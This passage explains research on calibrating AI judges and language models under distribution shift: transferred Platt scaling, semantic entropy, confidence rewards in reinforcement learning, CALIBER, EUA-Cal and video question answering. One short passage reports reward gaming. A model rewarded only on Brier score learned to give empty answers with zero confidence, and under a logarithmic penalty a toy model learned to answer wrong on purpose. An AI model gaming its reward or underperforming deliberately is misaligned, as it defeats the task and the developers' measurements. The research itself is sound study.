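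The corrected judges were still poor. The best correction lowered their average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would score by answering 0.5 every time. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from moving extreme probabilities towards the middle, which needs little knowledge of the target.

Afrin and Shihab checked that their implementation of importance weighting worked, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain its failure. They constructed a covariate shift from real judge scores, with labels they controlled. On this test, ordinary Platt scaling had a Brier score of 0.324, and estimated weights reduced it to 0.256, about the same as with the true weights. When they instead changed the relation between scores and answers, weighting made no difference, as the theory predicts.

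On the real transfers, a classifier using the words of the questions typically told source from target perfectly. Mathematics problems and coding tasks share little vocabulary, so all the source items looked about equally unlike the target. After the usual limits on extreme weights, nearly every item had the same weight, and the method reduced to ordinary Platt scaling. This suggests a lack of overlap, at least when word counts represent the questions. It does not establish whether covariate shift held, or whether a different representation would have provided enough overlap.

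Transferring a correction from another task was riskier for judges whose uncorrected probabilities were more accurate. For four such judges, newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on a source task made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers, while using 16 labels from the target task still helped on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only large commercial model in the audit, showed the same pattern, but one judge with 40 items per task is weak evidence.

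Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks could warn of a failed transfer. The difference had a correlation of 0.25 with the effect of Platt scaling, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. The signal is weak because calibration can fail without any change in overall accuracy. Suppose a calibrated judge gives half the answers a 1/4 probability of being correct and the other half 3/4. If, on a new task, the first group were correct 3/4 of the time and the second 1/4, overall accuracy would remain 50%, but the judge's probabilities would be off by 50 percentage points in both groups.

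Fitting a correction takes far fewer labels than proving that it has failed. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that uses the accuracy difference to show, with 95% confidence, that a correction's calibration error on the target exceeds ten points. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each task, the test detected only 13% of such failures. With 16 labels, a developer can fit a useful temperature but can barely check it, because an accuracy estimate of 68% would have a standard error of about 12 points.

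## Language models on unfamiliar tasks

Each judge in that audit answered a yes-or-no question, so a single probability described its whole predictive distribution. Most questions to a language model call for free text, so softmax can't divide the probability among a short list of answers. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as the model's confidence before they can test its calibration.

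### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If a question has lettered options, a researcher can take the probabilities of the letters and rescale them to add up to one, which gives a predictive distribution over the options, like a classifier's.

A researcher can estimate a model's confidence in a free-text answer by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This estimate is poorly calibrated for reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that such a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the final answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the estimate had an ECE of 0.36,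 but it still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method the paper compared.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times. If nine out of ten answers are the same, the confidence is 90%. This multiplies the computation needed, and someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

The easiest option is to ask the model to state a percentage. But the model generates that percentage as text, so it may not follow the laws of probability. For example, a model might state 80% for "Canberra" in one sample and 70% for "Sydney" in another, which total more than 100%. Damani and colleagues checked for this by sampling several answers to each question and adding up the average confidence stated for each distinct answer. On unfamiliar tasks, the totals exceeded 100% for both models they compared.

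The definition of calibration is the same in every case, but a model can be calibrated by one of these measures and badly miscalibrated by another.

### Entropy over wordings and over meanings

Free text also complicates predictive entropy, because one answer can have many wordings. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia many times. These are two invented outcomes:

| Share of samples | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
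|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" 30%, "It's Canberra" 30%, "The capital is Canberra" 30%, "Sydney" 10% | 1.31 | 0.33 |
| "Canberra" 30%, "Sydney" 30%, "Melbourne" 30%, "Perth" 10% | 1.31 | 1.31 |

In the first row the model gives the same answer 90% of the time and varies only the phrasing. In the second it has no clear answer. Entropy over wordings is the same in both, because it is a sum of two kinds of uncertainty:

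$$H(W) = H(M) + H(W \mid M)$$

Here $W$ is the wording and $M$ is its meaning. The last term is the uncertainty about how to phrase an answer once its meaning is fixed. It accounts for 0.99 of the 1.31 nats in the first row and is zero in the second.

Grouping a model's sampled answers by meaning before calculating their entropy removes the entropy that comes from different wordings of the same answer. Damani and colleagues credit this measure, called semantic entropy, to a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. It matters under distribution shift because a new task may call for longer answers, which can be phrased in more ways. Entropy over wordings would then rise even if the model's uncertainty about the answer stayed the same.

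Grouping answers by meaning takes judgement, since it isn't obvious whether "about 1.2 million" and "1.3 million" are the same answer. Like any other entropy, entropy over meanings is zero if every sampled answer is "Sydney", even when that answer is wrong.

### Which tasks count as unfamiliar

Researchers usually know an image classifier's source distribution because they chose the training photographs. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text that its developer may not disclose, and that text may include a benchmark's questions, their answers or pages that discuss them. Without access to the training text, nobody can establish that a question lies outside the source distribution.

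Studies tend to use "out of distribution" in a narrow sense, for tasks that were absent from the training meant to improve calibration. A model that has learned to state its confidence on mathematics problems might be tested on trivia, even if it has read thousands of trivia questions before. Such a test measures whether the calibration training transfers, but it may understate the errors on questions that are entirely new to the model.

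On unfamiliar tasks, confidence can be too low as well as too high. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to predict whether a language model would know the answer. The larger classifiers were very well calibrated on TriviaQA but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where they were mostly underconfident. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, their confidence scores were low throughout. Training on more varied tasks improved calibration, but the remaining errors were mostly overconfidence.

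### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. A wrong answer gets 0 whether the model expresses confidence or doubt.

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward:

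$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its probability $p$ of being right, which makes the Brier score proper. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. The maximum expected score, $p^2$, increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

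The correctness term is essential. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score over the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in a perfect ECE of 0.00 but an accuracy of zero.

Not every proper score can replace the Brier score here. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. In a toy prediction task, the model learned to do this on nearly every question. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty did not learn this behavior, and its results were only slightly worse than the Brier version's.

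The formula shows what the reward favours on the training questions. It gives no guarantee for other tasks, so the evidence there has to come from experiments. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, the new reward gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correctness reward, at nearly the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). They then tested both models on six tasks that were not in this training:

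| Unseen task | Accuracy: usual reward | Accuracy: new reward | ECE: usual reward | ECE: new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
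| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

For the model trained with the usual reward, the ECE in every row is almost exactly the error rate, as it would be if the model gave nearly 100% confidence for every answer. This model beats the new method on CommonsenseQA, but Damani and colleagues point out that its good score there is a coincidence. The questions are easy, so constant high confidence is about equal to the model's accuracy, but it doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones.

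The new method can produce both underconfidence and overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, the model is wrong only 9% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of its ECE of 0.30, and the rest must be underconfidence. By the same reasoning, most of the calibration error on SimpleQA must be overconfidence. The model's confidence seems to adapt to the difficulty of a new task, but not enough.

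Calibration results from a single test set can be misleading. A separate classifier was trained with a Brier loss to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.06 on SimpleQA, far better than the new method's, but 0.63 on GSM8K, where it was badly underconfident.

Averaged over the six tasks, the new reward lowered ECE from 0.46 to 0.21. Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. The reward mattered more than the prompt, since prompting the ordinary model to write this analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.39, while the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.26 without the analysis. The method also helped two other models of similar size, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration errors on unseen tasks often remain high in absolute terms.

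### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts reasoning or after it has an answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues argue in *CALIBER*, a June 2026 paper from Cohere Labs, that the first is an estimate of the probability that the model will solve the problem, while the second is an estimate of the probability that the particular answer it gave is correct.

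CALIBER trains a model to state both an early and a later estimate of its chance of being correct. If six of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the target for the early estimate is 0.75 in all eight. The target for the later estimate is 1 in the six correct attempts and 0 in the other two. With a squared penalty, single outcomes would in theory be an equally valid target for the early estimate, because they average to the success rate, but they are noisier. Using the success rate as the target for the later estimate would discourage the model from distinguishing its correct attempts from its wrong ones.

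Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared CALIBER with five alternatives. RLVR is the usual correctness reward, and RLCR is Damani and colleagues' method. The three "lite" methods simplify other published methods, so the results do not rank the originals. In COREA-lite, the model states its confidence after the answer, but the confidence is trained on the success rate. In CoCA-lite, the model states its confidence before the reasoning. DCPO-lite uses a target halfway between the success rate and the single outcome. The table uses CALIBER's later estimate, and all figures are ECE on tasks outside the calibration training.

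| Method | GPQA, 7B | GPQA, 30B | TriviaQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 30B | SimpleQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.609 | 0.400 | 0.317 | 0.418 | 0.789 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.161 | 0.144 | 0.546 | 0.437 |
| COREA-lite | 0.218 | 0.090 | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.464 | 0.492 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.387 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.183 | 0.661 | 0.756 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.119 | 0.540 | 0.374 |
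| CALIBER | 0.093 | 0.025 | 0.082 | 0.111 | 0.296 | 0.399 |

CALIBER has the lowest ECE in five of the six columns. For the 30B model, its lead is large on GPQA and small on TriviaQA. GPQA is also the smallest test, with 198 questions.

The exception is the 30B model on SimpleQA, where DCPO-lite has lower ECE but CALIBER has better discrimination (AUROC). The last row shows a hypothetical model that is also about 5% accurate and always states 5% confidence.

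| 30B model on SimpleQA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO-lite | 0.374 | 0.193 | 0.599 |
| CALIBER | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.673 |
| COREA-lite | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.683 |
| 5% for every answer | about 0 | 0.047 | 0.500 |

DCPO-lite is a better choice than CALIBER if the confidences must be used unadjusted, but neither method is usable that way. Both models' confidences average roughly 40% on answers that are nearly always wrong, and assigning 5% to every answer gives a far better Brier score than either method. A user with some labelled SimpleQA answers could lower the confidences, and CALIBER's would then be more informative than DCPO-lite's because they are better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. COREA-lite's ranking is slightly better still.

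Finlay and colleagues tested whether matching each estimate with its own target matters by training models with the two targets swapped. On the training task, the swapped 7B model was slightly better calibrated than CALIBER (0.024 against 0.028). CALIBER had the lower ECE on all three other tasks at both sizes, for example 0.111 against 0.256 for the 30B models on TriviaQA. The training schedules may explain part of this difference. Finlay and colleagues report that the swapped runs used 400 of their 500 steps for a warm-up phase, while CALIBER's 30B run used 100.

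The reasoning changed confidence only a little. On unseen tasks, the 7B model's later estimate averaged 5.0 points higher than its early one for correct answers and 3.6 points lower for wrong ones.

### Keeping the uncertainty of early training

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task, can also damage calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) reached its lowest point early in training and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. They observed this in image classifiers and in Llama3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions.

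Stopping early would give up the remaining gain in accuracy. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the model at the early stage and penalizes the final model for moving too far from the copy's predictions. For a training question with correct answer $y$, the usual loss pushes the probability of $y$ towards 1. With a penalty of strength $\alpha$, the best probability for answer $k$ becomes

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}[k = y] + \alpha\, p^{\text{early}}_k}{1 + \alpha}$$

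where $p^{\text{early}}_k$ is the early copy's probability. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a question on which the copy gave the correct answer 95% has a target of 99%, while one on which it gave 60% has a target of 93%. Harder questions thus keep more of their uncertainty. A second penalty does something similar using the copy's internal features, with higher probabilities for answers whose typical features are closer to those of the question.

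Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other sets. ARC-Challenge contains harder questions from the same collection, SciQ is also about science, and CommonsenseQA is about everyday knowledge. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to the option it chooses, and the table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Training method | ARC-Easy | SciQ | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
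|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| Label smoothing | 3.8 | 5.0 | 18.7 | 21.8 |
| Focal loss | 4.3 | 5.5 | 16.3 | 19.5 |
| EDL | 2.6 | 2.3 | 13.3 | 18.4 |
| IB-EDL | 2.5 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 16.1 |
| EUA-Cal | 1.7 | 2.5 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| *Accuracy, ordinary* | 92.8% | 92.4% | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| *Accuracy, EUA-Cal* | 92.7% | 92.2% | 77.6% | 73.1% |

Label smoothing and focal loss discourage extreme probabilities, and the two EDL methods train the model to estimate how much evidence supports each answer. Six other baselines (CRL, distillation, MbLS, CSAM, mixup and MIT-A) did worse than both EDL methods on all three unfamiliar sets.

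The ordinary model's ECE hardly changed on SciQ, where its accuracy was the same as on ARC-Easy, but rose sharply on the two datasets where its accuracy was lower. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 99% on ARC-Easy and 97% on CommonsenseQA. Its confidence would then have fallen by only two points while its accuracy fell by 21. The same calculation for EUA-Cal gives a fall in confidence of about nine points, which is a clear improvement but less than half of the fall in accuracy.

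EUA-Cal was about two points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge. The baselines don't include temperature scaling, which fits a single number, so it is unclear how much of the gain that method would have provided.

### Removing evidence from a video

Researchers can also create a shift by keeping the same questions and removing some of the information needed to answer them. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (January 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received either 15 to 18 frames from each video or only six.

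Removing two thirds of the frames lowered the average stated confidence from 83.2% to 80.4% and left the median at 90%. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when its evidence is insufficient, because its confidence should have fallen much more.

Calibration leads to a different conclusion, because the model was almost as well calibrated with six frames as with all of them. Accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%, so a calibrated model's confidence should have fallen by about four points, and this model's fell by about three. It was overconfident by seven points with all the frames and by eight with six. A confidence threshold also still worked. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, 9.0% were wrong with all the frames and 8.8% with six, though fewer answers reached that level with six. Ortiz acknowledges that videos can be repetitive and that six frames may be enough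 for many questions. How far confidence should fall depends on how many more answers the model gets wrong, which the number of missing frames predicts poorly.

Ortiz also used a separate prompt to measure the probabilities of the answer letters, and added a harder test in which all six frames came from one half of the video. Entropy is given as a share of its maximum.

| Frames | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration gap | Entropy |
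|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18, whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% | +4.7 | 0.298 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% | +6.3 | 0.282 |
| 6, first half | 77.3% | 86.1% | +8.8 | 0.319 |
| 6, second half | 78.7% | 87.2% | +8.5 | 0.302 |

These figures support Ortiz's concern better. With half of the video missing, accuracy fell by four to five points while confidence hardly changed, so the calibration gap nearly doubled. Entropy rose slightly in both cases, so the model would have passed a test that required only an increase in uncertainty. With 300 questions, each accuracy estimate has a standard error of more than two points, so the size of the change is uncertain.
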